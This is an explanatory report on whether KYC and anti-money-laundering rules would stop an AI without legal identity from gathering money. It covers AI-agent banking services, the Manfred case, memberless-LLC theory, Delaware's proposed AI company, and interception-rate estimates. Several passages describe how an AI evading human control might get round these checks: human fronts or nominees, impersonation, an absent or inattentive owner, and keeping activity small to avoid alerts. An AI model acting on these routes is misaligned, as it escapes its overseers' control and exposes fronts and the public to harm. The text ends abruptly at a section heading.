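# How far identity checks and anti-money-laundering controls would stop an AI with no legal identity

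## What do identity checks and money-laundering controls require?

Banks and other firms use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is, both before taking the customer on and throughout the relationship. These checks are part of anti-money-laundering (AML) controls, which also require firms to assess risk, monitor transactions, keep records and report suspicions to the authorities. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) defines money laundering as the processing of criminal proceeds to disguise their illegal origin.

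Governments designed these controls to stop human criminals. The controls also bear on a newer worry, that an AI system might try to gather money outside human control, perhaps to rent computing power or pay people to act for it. An AI has no passport, date of birth or legal identity, so a rule that every account must belong to an identified customer looks like an obstacle. How much it would hinder an AI depends on which firms the rules cover and what those firms must do.

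### Global standards and national law

Countries base their rules on the Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the global AML standards and assesses countries against them. FATF adopted the current Recommendations in February 2012 and last amended them in June 2026 (FATF, 2012). Countries have different legal and financial systems, so FATF expects each one to put the Recommendations, which are not themselves law, into force through measures that suit its circumstances.

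FATF puts pressure on countries by evaluating their controls and publishing lists of countries whose controls are weak. At its June 2026 meeting, it adopted evaluations of Canada and Türkiye (FATF, 2026), and each country evaluated in the current round receives a list of recommended actions with deadlines. Papua New Guinea is an example of how this pressure can work. According to UNODC, FATF put the country on its "grey list" in early 2014, the country enacted or amended several laws in 2015, and it came off the list in 2016.

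In the United States, the main statute is the Bank Secrecy Act, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) implements through detailed regulations. *Subpart B—Programs*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to have internal controls, independent testing, a named person in charge, staff training and procedures for continuing checks on customers. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) proposes a fundamental reform of these requirements. The Federal Reserve followed with a matching proposal in July. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), that proposal would have supervisors concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and worry less about technical ones.

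The European Union used to set anti-money-laundering rules through directives, which each member state wrote into its own law, with uneven results. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) replaces much of this national law with a single text that binds firms directly. According to its preamble, EU measures should be at least as stringent as the international ones. The regulation is already in force, but firms need to comply only from 10 July 2027, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Prevention of the use of the financial system* (2024). Until then, the older directive and the national laws based on it still apply.

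### One account, from application to confiscation

Suppose a woman who runs a small translation company applies online for a business account. The bank starts with *identification*, which means collecting facts about the customer. Before opening the account, a US bank must obtain a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth. The EU regulation's longer list includes a person's place of birth and nationality, and a company's legal form, registered office and the names of its legal representatives and any nominees (people who hold shares or a directorship on someone else's behalf). The bank must also understand what the account is for and, where necessary, find out how much money the customer expects to move and where it will come from. Customer due diligence is the legal duty to identify a customer, verify the identity and understand the purpose of the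 account.

Because the customer here is a company, the bank has to identify its beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. In the EU, that means anyone who holds a stake of 25% or more or controls the company by other means. This check matters most for a shell company, which has no significant operations or staff, because the bank can learn so little from the company's own records. US banks used to have to repeat the check every time a company opened another account. FinCEN lifted that requirement in February 2026, and Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports a plan to make the change permanent.

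If a bank looks for a company's owner and finds none, the EU regulation requires it to record that fact, then identify and verify the company's senior managers instead. A company with no discoverable owner therefore does not fail the check automatically. The bank must still identify a human being, though possibly one who does not control the money.

The next step is *verification*, in which the bank tests whether the facts it has collected are true. It may examine a passport or driving licence. In the US it may instead compare the applicant's details with a credit agency's files or a public database, or ask other banks for references. EU banks may accept approved forms of electronic identification, and they must check a company's owners against central registers. When the customer applies remotely, many firms add a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera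 at that moment.

US law requires that a bank be able to form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. A bank can meet that standard and still be wrong. The applicant may be a synthetic identity, which is a fabricated person usually built from a mixture of real and invented data, or a money mule, which is a real person whose account someone else uses to move money, with or without the mule's knowledge. A mule's documents are genuine and the face matches, so the bank can correctly verify the mule's identity without learning who controls the account.

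US and EU rules also differ on when banks must verify a customer's identity. A US bank may finish verification within a reasonable time after opening the account, and it sets the terms that apply until then. An EU bank must normally finish before opening the account, although it may open one that the customer cannot use until the checks are complete.

If somebody else operates the account for the translator, an EU bank must identify that person and confirm that she authorised them. These rules are hard to apply to software that moves money on a customer's behalf. Here, a "verified principal" means the identified person or company in whose name an AI agent acts. How the law treats an AI without a verified principal is a separate question.

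The bank also screens the names against lists of people under sanctions or suspected of terrorism, then gives the customer a *risk rating*. Low-risk customers may get simplified checks, while higher-risk customers get enhanced ones. Under the EU regulation, the bank must also update its information at least once a year for higher-risk customers and at least every five years for everyone else. A translation company with a few publishers as clients would probably get an ordinary rating.

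From then on the bank carries out *transaction monitoring*, comparing the account's activity with what it knows about the customer. Say the translator told the bank to expect a few thousand euros a month, and in the eighth month €90,000 arrives from forty strangers and leaves the same day. Monitoring software would probably raise an *alert*, an internal signal that an employee should review the account. An alert has no legal effect in itself, and the employee may find a good explanation and close it. The warning signs that UNODC takes from FATF include the immediate withdrawal of large sums received by wire, and a customer who knows little about the business they claim to run.

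If no explanation turns up, the bank files a *suspicious activity report* (SAR), a confidential report to the authorities about a transaction or customer it suspects. Many countries call it a suspicious transaction report. The eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires one where at least $5,000 is involved and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of several things:

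- The money comes from crime, or someone is disguising criminal money.
- The customer designed the transaction to evade the rules. This covers structuring, which means splitting transactions to keep each below a reporting threshold and is an offence in itself in many countries.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation.

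A US bank must report suspicious activity within 30 days of first detecting the relevant facts, or within 60 days if it has not identified a suspect. If a laundering scheme is in progress, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately. EU firms must report suspicious activity promptly, whatever the amount, to the national financial intelligence unit, the agency that receives and analyses such reports. In both systems, the bank must not tell the customer about the report.

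In the EU, a firm must hold a transaction it suspects until it has filed a report. If the financial intelligence unit gives no contrary instruction within three working days, the firm may weigh the risks and let the payment through. The US reporting rule has no comparable waiting period, so a report filed on day 29 may concern money that left on day one. A longer freeze normally requires an order from an authority.

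*Closure* is the bank's decision. An EU firm that cannot complete due diligence must refuse the customer or end the relationship, and must consider filing a report. US banks must have procedures for deciding when to refuse or close an account. Only the state can carry out *confiscation*, which takes the money permanently. Investigators have to trace the funds and, as a rule, persuade a court that they are connected with a crime. The usual measure of how well the whole system works is the interception rate, which is the share of criminal proceeds that authorities freeze, seize or confiscate.

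### Who has to do this, and who does not

Banks have the full set of duties in nearly every country, and many countries have extended them to other businesses that handle large sums, such as money transmitters, casinos and jewellers. Countries added cryptocurrency exchanges later. FATF did not define "virtual assets" and the firms that deal in them until October 2018, and it set out how its standards apply to them in June 2019.

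The EU regulation has one of the longer lists of businesses that must run these checks. It covers banks, payment firms and other financial institutions, cryptocurrency exchanges, and firms that hold customers' cryptocurrency. Company agents must carry out due diligence whenever they help create a company, whatever the sum involved. Lawyers, notaries and accountants are covered for certain kinds of work, and the list also includes estate agents, crowdfunding platforms and football agents. A firm may pay a contractor to run its identity checks, but it stays fully liable for them and must itself decide whether to accept a customer.

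Sellers of ordinary goods are mostly free of these duties. The EU's older directive covered traders who took more than €10,000 in cash, but legislators concluded that this had not worked because traders understood the rules poorly, supervision was lacking and few reports came in. The new regulation drops most of these traders and bans large cash payments instead. A shop that sells laptops, or a company that rents out servers, therefore has no duty under the regulation to establish who its customer is. It will often rely on the bank or card company that handles the payment, which does have to know its own customer. That protection is lost when the payment comes from a self-hosted wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by whoever holds its keys, because no firm in between has to identify the payer. It returns if the seller has to change the cryptocurrency into ordinary money at an exchange.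 How much else falls outside the rules varies with the country and the size of the payment.

### Criminal money and honest money

Textbooks divide laundering into three stages. Placement first brings criminal money into the financial system. Layering moves it through a series of transactions, often across borders, to break the trail back to the crime. Integration returns it to the criminal as apparently legitimate income. UNODC notes that launderers run the greatest risk of being caught at placement, because large amounts of cash attract attention.

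An AI that earned its money honestly, say by writing software for willing clients, would have nothing to launder, because laundering under the UN convention on organised crime involves property that the person knows to be the proceeds of crime. It would also have no cash to put into the financial system, which is the stage at which launderers are most exposed. Anti-money-laundering controls were built to find launderers, so some of them would work less well than others on such an AI.

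Identity checks apply to honest earnings more fully than the other controls do, because a bank must identify its customer whether or not the money is criminal. Reporting rules apply in part. A US bank must report a large enough transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose or explanation, even if it cannot point to a crime, and an EU firm must report suspicions that arise from its inability to complete due diligence. Confiscation applies least. If the money was earned without an offence, a court may have nothing to act on unless the actor broke the law in some other way, for example by opening the account with false papers. Figures on how much criminal money the authorities intercept are therefore a rough guide to how much of an unidentified actor's honest earnings they would intercept.

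### Five senses of "barrier"

Identity checks and money-laundering controls can keep an applicant out, as when a bank turns down someone it cannot identify, but they can also obstruct applicants without any being refused.

A control can *raise cost* by forcing an actor to buy documents or pay someone for the use of an account. It can *cause delay*, as with the EU's three-day hold or any check that waits for a human reviewer. It can *limit scale*, because an account that looks ordinary at €3,000 a month sets off alerts at €90,000, and spreading the money over thirty accounts means passing thirty sets of checks. It can also *expose the actor* by leaving records and reports that investigators can later use to work out who was behind the money. US banks, for example, must keep a customer's identifying information for five years after an account closes.

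A control may fail in one of these senses and work in another. When a money mule opens an account, the identity check has failed to keep out whoever is using the mule. It has still made the account harder to get, since somebody had to find the mule and perhaps pay them, and it has given the authorities the name of a real person they can question. A suspicious activity report usually doesn't block a transaction and may not delay one. It is useful almost entirely because it can expose the activity, which requires someone to read it.

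The senses can also conflict, because blocking a payment may warn the people behind it. EU law lets a firm carry out a transaction and inform the intelligence unit immediately afterwards if holding it would probably hinder the pursuit of those who stand to benefit. Similarly, a bank that doubts who really owns a company must not verify the senior managers' identities if doing so might tip off the customer.

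## What can an AI without legal identity not do, and who can stand in for it?

The law recognises natural persons, who are human beings, and legal persons, which are organisations such as companies and foundations that can own property, make contracts and appear in court in their own name. An AI system is neither, so it cannot own the money in an account, enter into the contract that opens one, or be sued if a payment goes wrong.

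US banking rules already cover some applicants who lack full legal standing, which suggests how they would treat an AI. The federal definition of a "customer", reproduced on the compliance website BankersOnline, covers a person who opens an account. If the account is for a child, or for a body with no legal personality such as a civic club, the customer is the individual who opens it. On that reasoning, someone who opened an account for their AI would be the customer, and the bank would check that person's identity.

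Outside a limited set of exemptions, a company must name a human who controls it, so an AI could not avoid involving a human by forming one. The US rule in the eCFR defines a beneficial owner through two tests, which *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the joint council of US bank supervisors (FFIEC), calls the ownership prong and the control prong. The ownership prong covers each individual, "if any", who holds 25% or more of the company, so there may be no owner to declare under this test. The control prong requires a single individual with significant responsibility for running the company, such as the chief executive.

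A US company also needs an employer identification number (EIN), a tax number that banks ask for when a company applies for an account. The EIN application names a "responsible party". The US tax agency, the IRS, requires online applicants to give that party's Social Security number or individual taxpayer number, and only government bodies may enter an EIN instead. Separate IRS instructions let foreign applicants apply without either number, but only if they are individuals.

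An AI can hold cryptocurrency by itself. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the exchange Coinbase, argued in March 2026 that identity checks stop AI agents from opening bank accounts, while a crypto wallet needs only a private key, according to FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts*. Coinbase had launched wallets for agents a month earlier, so he was also describing a market for its products. He is right that a wallet needs only a key, but the law would not treat the AI as the owner of the coins.

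### Four arrangements

So an AI can use a bank only through a person. The possible arrangements differ mainly in who controls the money once the account is open.

| Arrangement | Whose identity the bank checks | Who controls the money |
|---|---|---|
| An agent uses its owner's account with permission | The owner's, perhaps years before the agent existed | The owner, who can withdraw access |
| An agent completes the paperwork for a verified principal | The principal's | The principal, who sets the agent's limits |
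| An AI runs a company that a person owns | The owner's, along with the company's details | The AI from day to day, though the owner can overrule it |
| A human front lends a name | The front's | The AI, or whoever is behind it |

An agent that works through its owner's account meets no new identity check, because the bank has already checked the owner. Its access depends on whether the bank allows software to use the account. Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that JPMorgan and some other large US banks restrict agents' access to consumers' accounts, while smaller banks have begun to allow it.

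Several firms now sell an arrangement in which an AI runs a company that a person owns. Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* makes a commercial case for it. (An LLC, or limited liability company, is a flexible American form of company.) If one agent makes a costly mistake, creditors can normally reach only the assets of that agent's company, not those of the parent company, and the operator's other agents can keep working. Labasky, in *Clawprint*, advertises a similar service in Wyoming. A human "sponsor" legally owns the company, passes the identity check and remains legally responsible, while the company's operating agreement delegates authority to the agent. The host site has flagged the listing as suspicious, so it is better evidence of how such sellers understand the law than of a working service.

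A human front is different because the person the bank has verified does not control the money. In *Responsible Parties and Nominees*, guidance archived in 2012, the IRS refused to let nominees obtain EINs because they hide who owns a company and make tax evasion easier. The guidance defined the true responsible party as whoever "controls, manages, or directs" the company and its funds. A person who fronts for an AI does not meet that definition, and the AI cannot be named on the EIN application, so no one can fill it in truthfully.

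A front and a genuine owner can look identical in a bank's documents. An owner who has delegated everything and never opens a statement has the power to intervene but does not use it, and the documents would show nothing unusual.

### Meow: who was the human?

In April 2026 Meow, a US financial technology firm whose customers' accounts are held at partner banks, announced that AI agents could open and manage business accounts "on behalf of users". Its launch post, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), listed identity checks among the tasks an agent could complete. Some of the press took this to mean that banks had stopped asking for a human. The Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* reported that "that lock just came off", referring to the human signature that banks had always wanted.

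When an AI agent applies for a business bank account at Meow, a human must still complete the identity check, which Meow's chief executive describes as "the one step that requires a human, by design" (Arvanaghi, 2026, *Business Banking Account for an LLC*). The agent signs up with an email address it controls, retrieves the passcode from the inbox and fills in the application. It then sends a link to the human beneficial owner, who opens a page run by Plaid, an identity verification company, enters a Social Security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie. Arvanaghi says this takes about five minutes.

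Meow's agents therefore have a separate human behind each account rather than one person behind them all. In an example from June, *Form Your LLC in Claude* (Crawford, 2026) describes how an agent formed a Delaware company for Crawford, applied for its EIN and opened its account. Crawford answered four questions, went through the Plaid check and was the only person whose identity was verified. The partner bank then ran its own review, which can go deeper if the ownership looks unusual. Crawford does not reproduce the tax form but was apparently the company's sole owner, and IRS procedures allow a single-member company only one possible responsible party.

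An investor in Meow who tried the service had the same experience. The agent worked alone until it reached the verification documents, which the investor had to approve. Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026) says, "The agent isn't the legal account holder." Meow later took the same position in *A Safer Model for AI-Assisted Business Banking* (2026), which answers "No" to the question of whether an AI agent can be the verified holder of a business account.

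Meow's agents therefore complete the paperwork for verified principals. By default, an agent can read the account and prepare payments, but the owner must approve them. An owner who accepts the risk can switch on full autonomy, which lets the agent pay without approval. When Meow added company formation in May, Arvanaghi stressed in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (2026) that agents could not move money unilaterally by default. This default is a reasonable protection for customers against a mistaken agent, but it stops being a barrier to an AI that gathers money once one owner switches on full autonomy.

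### Manfred: a company without a human?

ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for agents, claimed on 1 May 2026 that its agent Manfred had formed a company without any direct instruction to do so. It pointed to the registration of an Aineko LLC in Ohio, JBizNews reported. Manfred also had an EIN, an insured US bank account and a crypto wallet. ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, said that "to the company's knowledge" no agent had done this before. CoinDesk first published his statement, and *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026) repeated it.

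The reports do not make clear who the responsible party was. JBizNews and Griffin name nobody, although Griffin notes that US law still ties ownership and liability to people or registered entities and that ClawBank has a human developer. Claw Times reports that no human told Manfred what to do at any step, but adds that the law allows an AI to form a company only if a human co-signs the initial filing. Both statements can be true, but together they describe a company that still involved a human.

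BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by a cryptocurrency infrastructure firm, is enthusiastic about the project but explains the problem well. Either ClawBank gave the tax agency a human's name, perhaps Conder's, in which case Manfred is not the controller on record, or the application contained something the agency would consider inaccurate. The bank account raises the same problem because Manfred has no passport or driving licence. The bank either accepted a human's document or made an unexplained exception.

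The mundane explanation is much more likely. Claw Times and BlockEden both report that Manfred used the tax agency's online form, which requires a responsible party's Social Security or taxpayer number. If they are right, somebody's number was entered. Conder is the obvious candidate because Conder's software company is in Kent, Ohio, the state where Aineko is registered, but that does not prove the number was Conder's.

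According to JBizNews, Manfred published a manifesto in April that mentioned a bank account, before it registered the Ohio company. If that is right, the account must at first have belonged to a customer other than Aineko.

Conder has since described another experiment, in which two agents agreed a contract over a logo. According to Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian contract*, Conder told them to find another legal entity and buy or sell something, and the agents chose the rest. Agents can plainly handle much of the work of forming and running a business, but Manfred's case does not show that a bank or the tax agency has accepted an agent without a human's details.

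### Could the last human leave?

A more serious challenge comes from company law. Since 2014 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing US statutes could leave a company under the control of software, with no human member at all. In 2017 Bayern, Burri and colleagues, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, set out the argument in five steps:

1. A person forms an LLC, as its only member, and files the paperwork with a state.
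2. That person enters into an operating agreement, the private contract that governs how the company behaves.
3. The agreement provides that the company will act as an autonomous system determines.
4. The person transfers to the company any equipment that the system runs on.
5. The person withdraws, and the company has no members left.

The third step is the most important. LLC law gives a company's founders great freedom over what their agreement says, so in Bayern's view the agreement can adopt the output of a computer program as the company's own acts. The AI would not become a legal person, but it could own property, make contracts and sue through the company. Nobody would have to decide whether the software was intelligent or conscious, because the law would be recognising a company in the ordinary way.

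The weakest point is the final step, in which the founder leaves and the company has no members. Bayern and colleagues accept that state statutes often do not permit or foresee such a company. New York law lets an LLC go without members for 180 days, or for another period set in its operating agreement, so much depends on whether a court would read "another period" to mean forever. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who examined the statutes of New York and other states in 2018, concluded that the memberless company would not work. However, he accepted a variant Bayern proposed in which two companies own each other, so that each still has a member when the founder leaves.

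German lawyers have debated the same question since 1915. A German limited company needs a person to form it, but it can later lose its only member, for instance by inheriting that member's shares. A few scholars think the company could then continue indefinitely. Others consider any act that would create such a company void. Most hold that it may exist for a transitional period before it is dissolved. One objection to letting it survive is that a company without members has nobody to make its decisions. Bayern and colleagues reply that this objection is much weaker when an autonomous system can make them.

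Even if Bayern is right about company law, a memberless company that applied for a bank account and told the truth would probably be refused. It would pass the ownership prong, since no individual owns 25%, but the control prong would still require it to name a human who runs it. The EU fallback to senior managers has the same effect. A company that had an account before its founder withdrew would be in a better position, because the bank would already have verified a real controller.

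Another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, took Bayern's argument as a warning that companies controlled by algorithms would help people evade responsibility, make illegal activity easier and weaken democratic control. LoPucki thinks lawmakers should stop algorithms from setting up companies without adequate human oversight. Brensing (2026) summarises the dispute in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* and thinks later beneficial ownership rules have met part of the concern, but points out that no jurisdiction has passed a law aimed specifically at such companies. Brensing would let AI systems run operating companies under a human-controlled holding company that bears ultimate liability.

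Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, argues in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) that criminal law relies on people's fear of prison, which an AI does not have. An AI could also set up hundreds of companies, each with limited liability, and leave creditors with no director or owner to pursue. Knobel proposes a "minimum human" requirement, under which every company would need at least one liable person, preferably resident in the country. Somebody would confirm that person's presence when the company forms and again whenever it changes hands. The check on changes of ownership is aimed at ready-made companies that an AI might buy, and it would also catch the founder's exit in Bayern's fifth step. Confirming a person's presence would not ensure that they had any real control. Knobel acknowledges that a hired nominee could attend the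 appointment, but a nominee who faced personal liability might charge more or refuse.

### Delaware's "artificial intelligence company"

In July 2026 Delaware, the leading US state for company formation, proposed to give AI-run businesses a legal form of their own. Its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, announced the plan with John Nay, the chief executive of Norm Ai, which is leading work on the framework. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an artificial intelligence company (AIC) as a separate legal entity whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage. An AIC could own property, take on obligations, and sue or be sued in its own name.

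Each AIC would have a single member, either a person or another entity, who would have to keep it adequately funded. The member would not owe the AIC's debts unless the member failed to fund it or used it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. The AIC would have to keep a log of its activities and tell everyone it dealt with that it was a temporary test entity without the state's endorsement. A committee that included the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court would decide which applicants to admit. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it, and the programme would expire after 30 months.

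Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban on AI-run companies would fail. If such businesses are coming anyway, they think it is better to have them in a supervised scheme, with capital behind them and a named defendant, than offshore on anonymous systems that no court can reach. Nay had already argued in a 2023 essay in *Science* that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI from operating a company with no human in charge.

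This argument is strongest for operators who want to obey the law. An AI trying to escape human control, or a person using one for crime, would have little reason to apply to a committee and keep a log, so the proposal would make honest AI businesses easier to see but do little about the others. Its backers also have an interest in its success, since Norm Ai would help build the framework and Delaware would host the companies.

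Knobel's objections apply here too, although the proposal addresses some of them. An AIC always has a member, and the capital rules give creditors something to claim. But the member can be another company, so a creditor or bank might have to follow a chain of ownership to find a human. The liability shield also protects the member when an agent does harm the member did not intend.

The new form also would not settle what a bank should do. Delaware cannot change the federal rules on bank customers, so an AIC that wanted an account would still have to name an individual with significant responsibility for running the company, even though its manager is designed to be software. If the member is a person, the AIC could presumably name that person, but the more it left its affairs to the agent, the less accurate that answer would be. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez do not address this. They exclude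 banking from the scheme, but that presumably means an AIC could not run a bank, and it does not settle how an AIC would get an account at one.

### How much human help is enough?

An AI with no human help cannot truthfully open a bank account. With one person's help, it can do most of what a small business does, even if that person doesn't share or know its aims. For example, an owner who completes Meow's five-minute identity check and switches on full autonomy lets the AI use a bank account without falsifying a document or breaking a rule.

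In that case, the rules still preserve an owner who can read the statements, cut off the agent and answer an investigator's questions. If the owner pays attention, an AI working against the owner's wishes would have to keep its activity small or ordinary enough to escape notice, which may restrict it more than the identity check did.

An AI could also deceive somebody. Knobel expects that agents could impersonate people to form companies and open accounts remotely, or hire a nominee to turn up in person, and the nominee might believe the client was an ordinary business. Criminals already recruit money mules for similar work, and they also use the identities of companies. *How a fraud ring weaponized New Jersey business filings* (Pape, 2026) describes an $11 million scheme in which fraudsters altered or invented records in the state's business registry and then opened accounts at about 30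 institutions. Because humans ran the scheme, it is evidence about registries and banks but offers little evidence of what an AI could do. Eight of the fraudsters have pleaded guilty. If an AI were behind such a scheme, any human front would face prison, but the AI would not.

The absent human may be the hardest case for a bank, because nobody need have lied. A founder passes every check and later withdraws, dies or stops looking. Brensing cites work by researchers at Google DeepMind on "orphan AI", a system whose principal has disappeared. Banks rarely need to recheck an ordinary company's ownership, so years could pass before they discovered that the founder was gone. Transaction monitoring would continue, but a business that kept earning and spending much as the founder had predicted would be unlikely to trigger an alert.

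One person can also help an AI get more than one account. Meow encourages customers to give each agent its own company and account, and Clawprint advertises a dashboard that shows sponsors every business they sponsor. But accounts that rely on the same person are all linked to that person's name, so an investigator who suspects one has a way to find the others.

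## What share of criminal money do the controls intercept?

By the best-known estimates, the controls intercept between 0.1% and about 2% of criminal money. At the lowest figure, criminals as a group keep $999 of every $1,000 they make. But these estimates are much less precise than they look, and they leave out most of the ways a control can act as a barrier. The controls might therefore still hinder an AI, even if they take very little from the people they were designed to catch.

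### Three well-known estimates

The 0.2% figure comes from a UNODC report, *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011). Pietschmann and Walker pooled earlier studies of criminal income and expressed each result as a share of GDP to compare different years and countries. Their best estimate was that crime brought in 3.6% of world GDP, or $2.1 trillion in 2009. They put the amount available for laundering at 2.7% of GDP, or $1.6 trillion, because criminals do not launder all of their income.

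The figure for seizures comes from US State Department data. Authorities in 38 of the 62 countries examined had seized about $3.1 billion in connection with money laundering, in 2010 or the latest available year. More than 80% of it was in North America. Dividing $3.1 billion by $1.6 trillion gives 0.19%.

Pietschmann and Walker contrasted this with drugs, where authorities seize more than 20% of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40% of its cocaine. They asked whether launderers are so much smarter than traffickers or whether something is wrong with the controls. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that cocaine is illegal in itself, so an officer who finds it can seize it, whereas a bank balance looks the same wherever it came from, so somebody has to connect it with a crime first.

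The figure of 0.1% comes from the financial crime researcher Ronald Pol. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes his estimate that authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. The $3 billion is close to the $3.1 billion in the UNODC report, and $3 trillion is about 3.6% of a world economy of $85 trillion. Pol's lower rate therefore probably reflects a larger estimate of criminal funds, and it is weak evidence that authorities had become worse at seizing money. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Pol warns that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings cannot be definitive.

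Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) gives a rate about ten times higher than UNODC's. Europol, the EU's police agency, asked national asset recovery offices how much they had frozen and confiscated between 2010 and 2014. Twenty-one offices supplied figures for frozen assets, but only 15 did for confiscated assets. The average amount frozen was 0.018% of the responding countries' average GDP, and Europol assumed that the same ratio held across the EU. That gave €2.4 billion frozen a year, and a similar calculation gave €1.2 billion confiscated. Europol then divided both figures by €110 billion, which Transcrime, an Italian research centre, had estimated to be the annual income of illicit markets in the EU.

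| Estimate | Money intercepted | Criminal money | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pietschmann and Walker | $3.1 billion seized | $1.6 trillion available for laundering | 0.2% |
| Pol | $3 billion intercepted | $3 trillion in proceeds | 0.1% |
| Europol, frozen | €2.4 billion | €110 billion from illicit markets | 2.2% |
| Europol, confiscated | €1.2 billion | €110 billion from illicit markets | 1.1% |

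More recent publications mostly repeat these estimates. Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* (2025) quotes Europol's estimate that authorities confiscate "approximately 2%" of criminal proceeds. Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%* reports that European ministers want countries to apply a 2024 directive on asset recovery quickly, because it lets authorities seize unexplained wealth. The confiscation rate may rise if countries do so.

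### What the seizure figures leave out

Nobody adds up everything that authorities take. Belgium's federal police seized €195 million in criminal assets in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Tackling crime in Belgium*. That total excludes money recovered through plea bargains, the market value of illegal goods, and anything that the finance ministry or the inspection services recovered. If illicit markets earned 0.9% of Belgium's GDP, the share Transcrime estimated for the EU, they made roughly €5.5 billion, and the federal police alone seized about 3.5% of it. This calculation is crude, especially for a country with a major drug port, but the resulting rate is 35 times Pol's.

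The UNODC and Europol figures are also hard to reconcile. If North America accounted for more than 80% of the UNODC's $3.1 billion, the rest of the world seized about $600 million at most. Europol's estimate for the EU alone, €2.4 billion, is several times that. The most likely reason is that the State Department counted seizures connected with money laundering, while the asset recovery offices reported criminal assets more generally. Adding Europol's estimate to the $3.1 billion would roughly double the global rate, to about 0.4%.

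Europol's figure may be far too low. To be conservative, Europol left the highest and lowest values out of its averages. One office reported €9.1 billion in frozen assets for 2010, almost four times Europol's estimate for the whole EU. In every year of the survey, the largest single report exceeded that estimate. Europol notes that some offices reported everything they held at the time, which may explain the large numbers. If the office did freeze €9.1 billion in one year, that alone would equal 8% of Transcrime's €110 billion.

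A rate also depends on the stage at which it is measured. Europol found that about half the value of frozen assets is eventually confiscated. The comparison is loose because a confiscation order may come three to six years after the freeze, and the property's value may have changed by then. Some of the money also goes back to victims before the final judgment, so it is not counted as confiscated even though the criminal has lost it.

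### An old and uncertain denominator

The total amount of criminal money is even harder to establish. The common claim that criminals launder 2 to 5% of the world's GDP each year comes from a speech that Michel Camdessus, then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gave to FATF in February 1998. He said that this "would probably be a consensus range" and that the IMF could not guarantee its accuracy. Pietschmann and Walker could find no documented method behind the range, although the World Bank has traced it to a 1996 IMF working paper.

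FATF had produced an earlier estimate, and its method is at least clear:

1. Drug sales in the United States and Europe in the late 1980s came to about $124 billion a year.
2. About $85 billion of that was available for laundering.
3. Drugs accounted for a quarter of all criminal proceeds, so the total was four times as large, or $340 billion.
4. That was 2% of world GDP.

The third step is an assumption that heavily affects the estimate. If drugs had brought in half of all criminal proceeds, the estimate would have been 1%. From 1996 to 2000, FATF tried to make the estimate more scientific, with help from national and international institutions, but gave up for lack of data. The economist Peter Reuter, who took part, later concluded that the available methods yield no more than "an indicative order of magnitude".

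The UNODC estimate of 2.7% falls within Camdessus's range, but it pools older studies, so it would retain any errors they share. The estimate also depends on what counts as crime. Pietschmann and Walker say that including tax and customs offences would push the total towards the top of the range or beyond it, while counting only transnational crime would reduce it to about 1% of GDP. In Reuter's figures, criminal income in the United States in 2000 was $224 billion without tax evasion and $779 billion with it.

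*Aggressive law enforcement may be fueling Europe's dirty money trade* (2022) describes a study in *Applied Economics* that estimated criminals launder up to $1.8 trillion a year through EU trade alone. That is more than UNODC's best estimate for all laundering worldwide.

Much of the gap between Europol's and UNODC's interception rates also comes from their different denominators. Transcrime put illicit markets at 0.9% of the EU's GDP, while UNODC put all criminal proceeds at 3.6% of the world's. Dividing Europol's figure for frozen assets, 0.018% of GDP, by the UNODC share gives an interception rate of 0.5% instead of 2.2%. Europol says its rates are higher because it compared seizures with all illicit proceeds rather than only the laundered part, but using the larger total would normally make a rate lower.

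The age of the 2 to 5% range is another problem. Public Accountant puts it at $800 billion to $2 trillion in 2025, which implies a world economy of $40 trillion, but the world economy had already reached $58 trillion in 2009. El Khoury (2026), a lawyer at the IMF, applies the range to a growing economy in *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* and concludes that decades of effort have not meaningfully curtailed laundering. El Khoury may be right, but applying a fixed percentage to a growing economy will always show that laundering has grown, whatever the controls have done.

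The true rate is probably between a fraction of 1% and a few per cent. Even adding the €9.1 billion from a single office to Europol's estimate for the whole EU, and keeping Transcrime's small denominator, gives a rate of only about 10%. Critics are therefore right that authorities take little of the money, but nobody knows enough to choose between 0.1% and 1%.

### The cost of compliance

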